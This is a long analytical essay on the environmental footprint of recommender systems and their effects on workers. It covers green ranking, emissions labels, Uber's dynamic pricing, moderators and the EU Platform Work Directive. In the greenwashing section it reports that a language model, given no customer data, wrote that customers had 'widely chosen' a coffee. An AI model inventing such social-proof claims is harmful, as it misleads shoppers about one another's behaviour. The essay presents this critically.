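The electricity a computer uses is its power multiplied by its running time and by an overhead factor for the data centre's cooling and power supply. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) multiplies this by the carbon intensity of the electricity, meaning the emissions per kilowatt-hour (kWh). For a model in regular use, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gives a formula that includes both training and serving:

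emissions = (training energy + requests × energy per request) × carbon intensity

The same paper says that most companies spend more energy on answering requests than on training.

The most detailed measurements for recommenders come from academic research. For *From Clicks to Carbon*, Vente, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024) read all 79 full papers from the 2013 and 2023 meetings of ACM RecSys, a leading conference in the field, to find out what a typical experiment involved. They then reproduced typical experiments from both years, using 23 algorithms and 13 datasets. A smart plug on each computer recorded the whole machine's energy use every half second. *Green Recommender Systems* (Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended the study with another computer and repeated measurements.

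The extended study estimates that an average 2023 paper used about 6,000 kWh, slightly less than the 6,854 kWh in the original. The calculation is

7 models × 3 datasets × 16 settings × 0.45 kWh = 151.2 kWh

151.2 kWh × 40 = 6,048 kWh

The factor of 40 covers prototypes, bugs and repeated runs. It is the median answer from interviews with software authors and practitioners, whose answers ranged from 5 to 300. Across that range, the total of 6,048 kWh could be as low as about 760 kWh or as high as 45,000 kWh. The smart plugs measured the 0.45 kWh carefully, but the total depends at least as much on the estimated factor of 40. At the world average carbon intensity of 481 grams per kWh, 6,048 kWh causes 2.9 tonnes of emissions.

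Deep learning models used about eight times as much energy per run as older methods (0.68 kWh versus 0.09 kWh) and were no more accurate on average. However, all the models ran with default settings. Tuning might have made the deep models more accurate, but it would also have widened the gap in energy use.

Emissions per run rose 42-fold between 2013 and 2023, from 7 grams to 295 grams. The first figure is for an older method on 2013 data and hardware, and the second is for a deep learning model on 2023 data and hardware, so the increase reflects larger datasets as well as more demanding models.

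Emissions also depend on location and equipment. Electricity in Sweden had a carbon intensity of 45 grams per kWh, compared with 535 grams in Asia. A MacBook Pro used a tenth of the energy of a modern workstation for the same experiments, although it took about three times as long.

These figures all come from research runs, where researchers train many models and discard most of them. A streaming service trains fewer models and uses them constantly. In the experiments, training a model took 0.41 kWh on average, and producing one list for every user took 0.04 kWh. Within a day, a service that refreshed every user's list hourly would use more energy producing lists than it had used to train the model.

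This can change which model is greener. One older model used almost no energy in training but 0.28 kWh for each round of lists. A deep learning model used 1.75 kWh in training but only 0.04 kWh per round, so its total was lower from the eighth round onwards. An operator that switched to older methods because of the eightfold difference could end up using more electricity.

Wegmeth and colleagues say that nobody can yet estimate the global footprint of recommenders accurately. Available industry figures are too broad to help much. Kalisvaart and colleagues report that data centres for Chinese e-commerce emit 11 million tonnes of CO₂e, compared with 14 million tonnes from the sector's transport, but those data centres also handle payments, stock and customer accounts. Large operators could provide the missing data by metering the servers that run their recommenders and publishing the energy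 used per thousand recommendation lists.

### The energy of extra use

Operators use autoplay and endless feeds to lengthen sessions. To estimate the extra energy, an operator can run an A/B test with autoplay switched off and multiply the difference in viewing time by the energy the data centre, network and user's device use per hour of viewing.

Suppose autoplay adds ten minutes a day for each of 100 million users, and an hour of viewing takes 0.1 kWh. Each user's consumption rises by only about 6 kWh a year, but together they use about 600 million kWh more a year, which causes roughly 290,000 tonnes of emissions at the world average carbon intensity of electricity.

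The energy per hour is the least reliable number in this calculation. Network equipment draws nearly the same power whether or not one more person is watching, so dividing its total consumption by total viewing hours exaggerates the effect of a single hour, but growing demand eventually leads companies to build more equipment. The operator should also subtract the energy people would have used doing something else, which may be small if they would have gone to bed or large if they would have gone for a drive.

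Kalisvaart and colleagues assume that each visit to an online shop causes 5 grams of emissions, and estimate that all visits to Amazon cause about 135,000 tonnes. That is about 0.2% of the 71 million tonnes Amazon reported for 2021. They suggest that better recommendations could reduce repeat visits, but a shop could cut emissions much more by changing what people buy.

### Ranking greener items higher

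The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty for emissions from the ranking score. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026), in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, use the formula

score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × footprint

where relevance and footprint both run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much emissions count. With λ at 0, the original ranking stays as it was. A hypothetical shop that sets λ to 0.3 might get these scores:

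| Item | Relevance | Footprint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kettle | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Second kettle | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Tea towel | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

The second kettle moves above the first, as the shop wanted, but so does the tea towel, which is no use to someone who needs to boil water.

Vestrum and colleagues tested the formula on Amazon review data for home and kitchen products, sports and outdoor products, and electronics. The data did not include emissions, so they used a language model to estimate each product's emissions from its title and five similar products with known footprints. They then looked for the largest cut they could make to the average footprint of the ten recommended items without reducing accuracy by more than 5%.

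For home and kitchen products, all three recommenders tested allowed cuts of more than 80%. For electronics, one recommender allowed 86.3% and another only 7.6%. The recommender that allowed the smallest cut was also the most accurate, so operators that already have a good model may face a bigger trade-off from green ranking than these averages suggest.

Vestrum and colleagues think that home and kitchen products offer many low-carbon substitutes. They may be right, but the formula does not require a replacement to serve the same purpose, so some of the 80% may come from low-carbon items, such as tea towels, that are not real substitutes. A shop can avoid this by comparing footprints only within a product type.

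The footprint estimates were also rough. On 771 products with known footprints, half of the estimates were off by more than about 59 kg, which can exceed the footprint of a small household item. Averaging the footprints of the five similar products ranked items more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.52 for the language model (1 would be perfect). The researchers chose the language model because its absolute errors were smaller, but a shop that only needs to know which of two kettles has the smaller footprint might do better with the average.

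For recipes, Kalisvaart and colleagues used a similar weighted sum of predicted rating and greenness. In lists of 20, one setting raised their greenness measure by 72.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.7%. Most of the recipes in the test had the top rating, so even a random order scored 0.86 for accuracy, compared with 0.95 for the original recommender. The 2.7% loss is therefore more than a quarter of the recommender's advantage over a random order.

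Both studies used old ratings or reviews and did not present the lists to users, so they show that greener lists are possible but not that people would choose differently.

### Explaining and labelling greener items

An operator can also leave the order alone and change what it tells people about the items. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* reports two experiments from 2026 with 529 people in total. Each participant stated some preferences and then saw four matching instant coffees or hotels. Two of the four had an environmental advantage, such as recyclable packaging or a certificate. A language model wrote a short explanation for every item, and different groups saw different kinds:

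| Explanation of the greener items | Share choosing a greener item |
|---|---|
| Match with preferences only | 51% |
| Plain statement of the environmental advantage | 54% |
| Statement of the benefit it brings | 69% |
| Statement that other customers choose it for this reason | 67% |

The plain statement made no significant difference, but the last two did. Satisfaction with the choice did not fall. The results were similar for coffee and hotels. But participants spent no money and saw no prices or real brands. The greener items also carried a badge in all three groups that received environmental information, because a pilot had found much weaker effects from text alone. According to the study, nudges often work less well in large real-world deployments than in academic experiments.

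In *Less is More*, Tran, Polat-Erdeniz and colleagues (2024) went further and wrote explanations that encourage people to buy less, for example by pointing out that books in their basket cover the same topics. Their 158 participants, most of them students, ranked the messages by how persuasive they seemed. For food and cars, appeals to experts ranked highest and appeals to what most customers do ranked lowest. The low ranking conflicts with the success of the customer messages for coffee and hotels, but people are poor judges of what will persuade them, and this study did not observe any choices.

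Flights provide better evidence because many booking services already display emissions. Google Flights has done so since October 2021, according to the notes to Georgetown Law's *Turning the Sky Green*. ESG News reports that emissions data from the non-profit Travalyst, based on a model Google developed, have appeared in more than 65 billion flight searches on services including Expedia and Skyscanner. In a 2024 randomised trial, described in AEA RCT Registry's *Shifting Consumers to Green Consumptions*, the travel agency Trip.com labelled the 20% of flights on each route with the lowest emissions per seat. Google Maps introduced fuel-saving routes in 2021, and Amazon began labelling products with environmental certificates in 2020.

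Emissions labels seem to work better when they include comparisons than when they show only numbers. In an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 people, *Effects of emissions labels on consumer choice of lower-emission flights* found that showing the amount of emissions had no effect on hypothetical holiday choices. Labels that also compared the flight with others raised the share of low-emission choices by 4 to 6 percentage points.

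Real bookings also changed after comparison platforms began displaying flight emissions. Resources for the Future's *New Research Finds That Information on Flight Emissions Changes Booking Behavior* describes an analysis of US domestic flights on more than 1,000 routes from 2018 to 2022. According to Resources' *Information on Flight Emissions Changes How Travelers Book Flights*, no comparison platform displayed emissions before April 2019, and seven began doing so over the following years. The researchers compared states where these platforms were popular with states where they were not. Before disclosure, travellers hardly responded to differences in emissions between flights on the same route. The analysis controlled for fares, airlines and aircraft, but the pandemic fell in the middle of the period and may have affected states differently.

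### One recommendation and one flight

The research measurements allow a rough comparison between the emissions a recommender could save and those caused by the energy it uses. Producing a list for every user took 0.04 kWh on average, and the datasets averaged about 58,000 users. One list therefore took about 0.0000007 kWh, which causes 0.0003 grams of emissions at the world average for electricity.

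This figure is certainly too low for a real service, which runs larger models and also uses energy for the network and the user's screen. Kalisvaart and colleagues assume a more cautious 5 grams for a visit to a shopping site. For the flight, Wegmeth and colleagues equate 782.5 tonnes with 338 passenger flights from New York to Melbourne, or 2.3 tonnes each.

| Activity | Emissions (CO₂e) |
|---|---|
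| Producing one list in a research run | 0.0003 g |
| One visit to a shopping site | 5 g |
| 1% of a passenger's flight from New York to Melbourne | 23,000 g |
| The whole flight | 2,300,000 g |

Most recommendations don't change what people choose, so the comparison has to include the emissions from those too. If a label changes 5 choices in 100, roughly the effect in the holiday experiment, the service needs 20 bookings to change one. At ten visits per booking, that is 200 visits, which emit 1 kg. Switching one passenger to a flight with 1% lower emissions saves 23 kg, still more than 20 times what the visits emit.

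The operators of a travel site should therefore worry much more about what it recommends than about the electricity its recommender uses. For a music service, computing and extra use are worth reducing, because playing one song instead of another makes almost no difference to emissions.

### Baselines and rebound

The saving of 23 kg assumes that the passenger would otherwise have taken the other flight. If the site's recommendations lead one extra person to fly to Melbourne, the emissions from that flight cancel the savings from 100 such switches. Emissions also fall only if enough passengers switch for the airline to change its aircraft or timetable, because a scheduled plane burns almost as much fuel with one passenger fewer.

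Low-carbon labels also depend on a baseline. Trip.com's rule guarantees that some flights on every route are labelled low-carbon, including on short routes with a good train service. The label helps someone choosing between two flights, but someone who might have taken the train could conclude that flying is a green choice. A travel service that also sells train tickets should compare flights with trains.

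Even estimates of a single flight's emissions depend on who calculates them. ICCT, a research organisation for clean transport, compared platforms' estimates for a return trip between Los Angeles and New York in October 2021. The platforms disagreed about the amounts and how the airlines compared. Two platforms that used the same model still differed by about 8% for the same flights. A ranking that rewards a 1% advantage therefore mostly rewards errors in the estimates, so an operator should treat flights as equal unless the gap is larger than the likely error.

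Rebound occurs when people respond to a saving by consuming more, which cancels part of it. A customer who buys a smaller car may spend the money saved on a holiday. One message that Tran and colleagues tested offers shoppers a 25% voucher for their next book purchase if they take a book out of their basket, which could just postpone the purchase. If a shop tracks average emissions per item, it would record a fall in that average as an improvement even if customers bought twice as many items. The shop should compare total emissions per customer between the two groups in an A/B test, although this still misses what customers buy elsewhere.

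Returns are easier to reduce, because doing so also saves the shop money. A clothes shop that recommends the right size, for example, doesn't have to pay to handle the parcel twice. Kalisvaart and colleagues attribute about 25% of e-commerce emissions to returns.

### Greenwashing and steering purchases

Greenwashing means making a product or company seem better for the environment than it is. Language models make this easy to do by accident. In the coffee and hotel experiments, the researchers gave the model the item's attributes and the participant's preferences and prompted it to describe what similar customers had done, but gave it no data on those customers. The model still wrote that customers had "widely chosen" a coffee for its recyclable packaging. The researchers found support for 99.2% of the environmental claims in the explanations, but they checked only the packaging or certificate,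 not the behaviour of other customers.

A real shop that copied this method would mislead people about one another. It should use the message only when sales figures support it, and even these show what people bought and not why. The statements of benefit also need care. One explanation said that a hotel's certificate helped preserve the planet "for generations to come", which is a large claim to make for a certificate. Likewise, shoppers can infer little from recyclable packaging about the emissions from growing and drying the coffee. Vestrum and colleagues point to a 2024 EU directive, which bans generic environmental claims such as "environmentally friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance.

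Even honest steering may annoy customers who want to choose for themselves, although many may welcome the help. ESG News cites Travalyst's finding that 47% of travellers consider sustainability a priority when booking, while 63% do not want to spend time researching it. But Kalisvaart and colleagues mention a study in which people were less keen on a green product when an AI system recommended it than when a person did. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* also cites evidence that nudges can make people think less of a recommender and want to use it less.

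Price is a more serious difficulty. Greener products sometimes cost more, and a shop that moves cheap products down the page disadvantages customers with little money. In the National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Nudging Consumers Toward Greener Air Travel by Adding Carbon to the Equation*, more than 450 university employees chose between hypothetical flights for business trips and were willing to pay about $200 per ton of emissions saved. That comes to less than $5 for the 23 kg in the Melbourne example, and employers usually pay for business trips.

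An operator can justify considering emissions when it ranks products of the same type and similar price, where customers lose little. It should leave the other products easy to find and let people sort by price alone. If it goes further, it is spending its customers' money on a goal they may not share, and it would need to ask them first.

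## Worker rights: creators, platform workers, moderators and data labellers

When a shop promotes next-day delivery, it affects not only its customers but also the workers who have to take each order off the shelf that night and drive it across town the next day. Recommenders affect many people's work in the same way, even though the operator often employs none of them.

Musicians, video makers and sellers earn more when their items rank higher. Drivers and couriers depend on matching systems that select which jobs they see. Content moderators judge whether posts break a platform's rules, and data labellers tag examples, such as photographs, that are used to train software to make similar judgements. Warehouse staff have to meet the delivery speeds that platforms promise in their rankings.

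| Whose work | Design decision | Rights most at stake | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians, video makers, sellers | How the ranking shares out exposure, and whether people can buy more | Pay, explanation | Median income before and after a ranking change |
| Drivers, couriers | Which jobs each person sees, at what pay, and how refusals and ratings count | Pay, predictable hours, appeal, organising | Pay per hour logged in; share of suspensions reversed |
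| Moderators | Order and length of the queue of posts to review | Safety | Minutes of violent material per shift |
| Data labellers | Who gets each task, and which time counts as paid | Pay, appeal | Pay per hour, including unpaid time |
| Warehouse and delivery staff | How much fast delivery counts in the ranking | Safety | Injuries per million parcels, by promised delivery time |

### Uber's pay and pricing

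Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts a driver's time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a request, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, calculated pay both ways. From 2020 to 2024, it averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

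The data came from Uber's systems. People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data companies hold about them, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested this data on behalf of UK drivers. The files of 258 drivers covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with the organisation for two years, and a session with 15 drivers helped them decide what to measure.

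They mainly wanted to know what changed when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023 and reached the whole UK by summer. Previously, the fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share of 20%, later 25%. Now Uber calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors such as location, time of day and how likely someone is to cancel. Uber's chief executive described the aim to investors as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This is a form of personalised recommendation that offers jobs to drivers and also sets their pay.

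| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour from acceptance to drop-off, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept after paying the driver, per hour of trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. The last row compares January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024, because Uber's files did not include passengers' fares for the year in between.

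Hourly pay fell by 3% on Uber's definition of working time and by 14% on the tribunal's, which also counts time spent waiting for a job. Comparing the two hourly rates suggests that drivers spent about 40% of their logged-in time waiting before the change and 47% after it. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

Uber has said that its share remained stable, and the mean supports this, but the source of the money changed. Uber took a larger share of higher fares, sometimes more than half, while on some other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. A company that keeps 40% of a £40 fare and 10% of a £10 fare has an average share of 25% but keeps 34% of the money. This helps to explain how Uber could keep 38% more per hour of trips with the same average share. If those amounts are not adjusted for inflation, part of the increase reflects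 higher prices.

Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues also conclude that pay became harder to predict, but this is the weakest of the findings. They trained models on more than 60 facts about each trip and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, while one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, which would be surprising if the new prices had broken with the old pattern. The problem may lie in the 2022 data, since the contents of Uber's files changed that February.

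The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. The drivers were volunteers from among the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and some may have joined because of a grievance. Participants also said that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would make all drivers wait longer for trips. That would hardly excuse Uber, which decides how many drivers to admit. Extra drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost Uber little, because it does not pay drivers for waiting time.

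Reporting pay per logged-in hour would at least reveal the problem. Paying for waiting time would do more, because the company would then bear some of the cost of having too many drivers on the road. It might respond by limiting how many can log in at once, and drivers who value choosing their own hours would lose some of that freedom. As a milder remedy, one driver suggested that Uber use its demand forecasts to advise drivers when to work.

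### Ratings, penalties and appeals

A matching system can also determine who keeps working. The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or when their customer reviews were too low, and persistently low reviews could lead to a permanent ban. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

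Such systems make many mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), by Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, describes a survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. An operator should track both the share of suspensions it reverses and the number of people who appeal, because a low reversal rate could mean either that the decisions are good or that nobody can reach the appeals desk.

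Ratings also affect safety. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The operator could remove this pressure by letting drivers refuse a ride on safety grounds without affecting their rating or later offers. Some drivers would misuse the option to avoid badly paid trips, but the operator could investigate those who use it unusually often.

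*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 Indian workers in ride-hailing, delivery and home services, and 21 other people involved in the industry. Workers described penalties for things they could not control, such as traffic, and some penalties could wipe out a week's income. They did not understand how the apps allocated jobs, and suspected that the apps favoured newcomers or people who worked longer hours. They used the chat support more than any other feature, but it handled penalties and deactivations poorly. They wanted to be able to reach a human within a fixed time.

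Many of these workers believed people at the company made the decisions, though algorithms allocated the work. They were partly right, since people choose the targets and penalties that the software applies. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of these problems are, and one researcher used to work for an Indian platform. Still, the complaints match those in Texas and France closely enough that operators should expect them on their own platforms.

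A rule can also punish organising without mentioning it. Deliveroo in Italy gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike, and a Bologna court ruled this unlawful in 2020. An engineer could easily have seen the rule as a neutral measure of reliability. Any score that lowers a worker's rank for being absent needs exceptions for legally protected absences.

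### Moderators, labellers and warehouse staff

Data labellers often find work on crowdsourcing platforms, which split a large job into small tasks and distribute them to many people. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on such work from 2015 to 2024. The papers report low pay, suspensions without notice and algorithms that offer fewer tasks to people from some regions. Platforms also don't pay for time spent waiting for tasks or learning to use tools. If a labeller earns $6 for an hour of accepted tasks but spends another hour searching for them, the real rate is $3 an hour. As with Uber, the platform's figures will overstate hourly pay if they count only paid time.

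Moderators face a greater risk to their health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. In Kenya, former Facebook moderators sued its parent company Meta and the contractor that employed them. More than 140 of them were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports filed in the case in 2024. People who join a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, so we can't tell from these figures how common the illness is. But the harm is serious enough that an operator should measure it among its own moderators, including those who work for contractors.

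A moderator's queue is a ranked list. Putting the posts most likely to be dangerous first protects the public sooner, but it may also give one moderator eight hours of violent posts. The operator can keep this order but spread the worst posts across more moderators and limit how many each sees per shift. It can also blur images until the moderator chooses to see them. How the operator ranks users' feeds also affects moderators, because promoting hostile posts gives them more to review.

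Kumar and Narayanan report that handheld devices and better layouts raise output in Indian "dark stores", small warehouses that serve only online orders. Rigid targets don't allow for floods and heat, and workers may be penalised for the delays. This evidence concerns the targets, not the recommender, but a shop that ranks items higher for fast delivery gives sellers a reason to promise speeds that workers then have to meet. An A/B test could show how many customers choose faster delivery because of the ranking. If most of them would have been happy to wait, the shop is putting its staff under pressure for very little benefit. The shop could also turn off the ranking boost automatically in dangerous weather.

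### The Platform Work Directive

The main European law on these matters is *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It applies to digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise paid work at a customer's request. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates, as Simet and Bacciarelli note, that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed.

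The directive sets no wage or maximum working hours of its own. Employees get these protections from other laws, so a courier's pay depends heavily on winning the argument about status. Many of the directive's rules on algorithms, however, also protect people who really are self-employed:

| Right | What the platform must do | Does it cover the self-employed? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Disclose the main criteria behind automated decisions and their relative importance | Yes |
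| Human decision | Have a person decide whether to suspend or close an account | Yes |
| Appeal | Answer a request for review in writing within two weeks | Yes, except for some business users |
| Privacy | Avoid processing data on workers' emotions or predicting who will organise | Yes |
| Organising | Provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another | Yes |
| Safety | Assess the system's risks and avoid putting undue pressure on workers | No |
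| Consultation | Consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes | No |

Under such rules, Uber could still have introduced dynamic pricing, but it would first have had to tell drivers which factors would determine their pay and how much each mattered. The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. These evaluations are more promising than a written explanation because the representatives can ask for figures such as pay per logged-in hour. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to advise the representatives during consultations.

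EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

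If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, a courier there normally cannot enforce it against a private company. EU data protection law, the basis for the Dutch fine, already applies throughout the EU. It covers automated suspensions and access to data but does not make anyone an employee.

Subcontracting may weaken the directive even where countries adopt it. In German food delivery, platforms can hire couriers through other firms. A small subcontractor can pay a courier's wages, but it has no control over the algorithm that assigns the orders. The directive requires that people hired through an intermediary get the same protection, but leaves each country to decide how. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted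 labour.

The directive also covers only work performed in the EU. Its preamble mentions platforms for small online tasks, such as tagging, so a labeller in Lisbon could qualify, but one in Nairobi would not, even if the client were in Paris. The International Labour Organization's new treaty on platform work could fill part of this gap, but only in countries that ratify it.

### Ranking duties towards sellers

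Someone who sells pottery through an online marketplace is unlikely to count as its employee, but the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation gives such sellers more limited rights. Article 5 requires a marketplace to state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why they matter more than others. If sellers can pay for a better rank, the marketplace must also describe how this works and what effect it has. Platforms must give reasons when they restrict or suspend a seller, and larger platforms must handle complaints.

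None of this entitles the potter to a fair rank. She can learn that delivery speed affects her rank, but the marketplace doesn't have to tell her how much income she will lose because her pots take a week to make. An operator that cared about this could estimate how a ranking change would affect small sellers before making it, and give them time to adapt.

The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, according to *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a summary by the European Parliament. The repeal was still a proposal in March 2026, when Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, pointed out that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation's definitions. In June the Parliament approved a text with a similar name, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial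 intelligence* (2026), but it amends different laws. The regulation therefore probably still applies in December 2026, though a seller who relies on it should check whether the package containing the repeal has passed.

A repeal would also create a problem in the Platform Work Directive, which uses the regulation's definition of a business user to decide who cannot claim a human review. If legislators repeal the regulation without changing that clause, some self-employed people could lose their rights under the regulation and still be unable to claim a review under the directive.

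### More exposure for lower royalties

A streaming service can sell exposure without charging upfront. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, introduced in 2020, artists or their labels choose songs, and Spotify makes those songs more likely to appear in settings such as radio and autoplay. In return, Spotify keeps a share of the recording royalties from plays in those settings (30% in the terms it had published by 2025). Plays elsewhere earn the full royalty. Spotify does not guarantee that a song will get more plays.

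A band that gives up 30% of its royalties needs 43% more plays in those settings to earn the same amount, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43. It may need fewer if people who discover the song there later play it elsewhere. This could be a reasonable deal for a new band that can't afford advertising.

The difficulty appears when other bands can take the same deal. Suppose two similar bands share 20,000 radio plays a month, at £3 per 1,000 plays. If only one of them joins, it gets 15,000 of the plays. The first band's monthly royalties are then:

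| | Second band stays out | Second band joins |
|---|---|---|
| **First band stays out** | £30.00 | £15.00 |
| **First band joins** | £31.50 | £21.00 |

Each band earns more by joining, whatever the other does, so both freely choose to join. Each then earns £21 instead of £30 for the same 10,000 plays, and the service keeps the combined difference of £18.

The numbers are invented, and real programmes may turn out better if promotion increases total listening or if only songs with a good chance of success join. The service can check this by tracking total royalties per 1,000 plays in the promoted settings, along with total listening. If royalties per play fall and listening does not grow, the programme only moves money from musicians to the company. The service could then cap the number of promoted places, so bands outside the programme keep most of their exposure. It could also reserve free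 places for new artists, as recommenders already do when they explore.

Another possibility is to let listeners choose between recommenders made by different companies. Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, simulated this with data on 600 film viewers and ten film providers, one of which offered only Westerns. With a single mainstream recommender, the Westerns provider did much worse than the rest. When viewers could switch to a recommender for Westerns, that provider became one of the more successful, and the others lost some income they had earned by showing films to people who did not much want them.

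The simulation somewhat overstates the benefits of switching because viewers had to choose a film every day even if they liked none. In one version, mainstream viewers who tried the new recommender therefore had to pick a Western. But the simulation shows that a specialist's low income can result from the recommender rather than from a lack of interested viewers.

### Whether creators count as workers

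There is a serious case for treating creators as workers. A musician on a streaming service cannot negotiate her royalty rate or see how the service ranks music, and she may lose most of her income after a change she had no say in. In these respects she is in a weaker position than many self-employed plumbers, who set their own prices and know their customers.

But she decides what to record and when. She can usually offer the same recording to several services at once, whereas a driver can carry only one company's passenger at a time. The Platform Work Directive reflects this difference in its preamble, which says that a platform that merely displays service providers to customers does not organise their work. A listener who plays a finished song also hasn't asked the musician to do anything. A video maker whose contract with a platform fixed her hours and topics would have a much stronger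 claim.

A minimum hourly wage would also fit most creators badly. A driver waiting for a passenger is available for work that Uber may need done, but someone who spends a month on a song takes the risk that nobody will want it. A service that had to pay for every hour spent on uploads would probably stop accepting them from strangers, which would hurt unknown musicians most. It is therefore reasonable to say that most creators are not workers and that an operator does not owe them a wage.

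Creators should still get explanations, notice of changes and human appeals. The case for these rights rests on the operator's power over someone's income, and the directive already extends them to couriers who are truly self-employed. Creators already have some of this protection. Data protection law gives them access to their personal data, and the DSA requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post for breaking their rules. The platform-to-business regulation covers sellers, but it probably does not cover most musicians on streaming services, because listeners pay the service and do not buy from the musician. An operator could give creators all of these rights before their legal status is settled.

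Being self-employed disadvantages creators most when they try to organise. The two bands could escape their dilemma by agreeing to refuse the lower royalty. Employees could do the equivalent through a union, but self-employed people who jointly refuse a price may break competition law. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines protect some collective agreements on working conditions by self-employed people who work alone, but it is uncertain whether a boycott of Discovery Mode would qualify. A service that wanted to know whether musicians accept its terms willingly could invite their organisations to negotiate the royalty, within the limits of competition law, and agree not to launch the programme without a deal.

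## Weighing the interests against engagement

An operator that can measure all four interests, as well as predict engagement, still has only one list to put in order.

### Three posts in six orders

A feed has three posts about a hospital that may close. Post A mocks the people who voted for the governing party, post B is an angry column by a nurse, and post C explains the plan and quotes both sides. The operator predicts engagement with each post, and its editors score each post's value to public discourse, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

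| Post | Engagement | Public discourse |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 |

To score a whole list, the operator multiplies each post's score by the position discount for its rank (1, 0.63 or 0.50), adds up the results and divides by the sum of the discounts. If B comes first, C second and A third, the list's discourse score is

(1 × 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) ÷ 2.13 = 0.52

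The six possible orders compare as follows:

| Order | Engagement | Public discourse | Engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.41 | – |
| A, C, B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| B, A, C | 0.78 | 0.48 | 2.2% |
| B, C, A | 0.76 | 0.52 | 4.5% |
| C, A, B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 8.0% |
| C, B, A | 0.73 | 0.59 | 8.8% |

Each step down the table improves discourse and reduces engagement. All six orders are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other order does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Arithmetic alone therefore can't rule any of them out. Somebody has to decide how much engagement to give up for better discourse, and each of the usual methods for combining goals has an answer built into it.

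### Adding the goals together

The most common method is a weighted sum, as in the formula for greener products:

score = (1 − λ) × engagement + λ × discourse

At λ = 0, the order is A, B, C. B overtakes A at λ = 0.20, C overtakes A at 0.27, and C overtakes B at 0.33.

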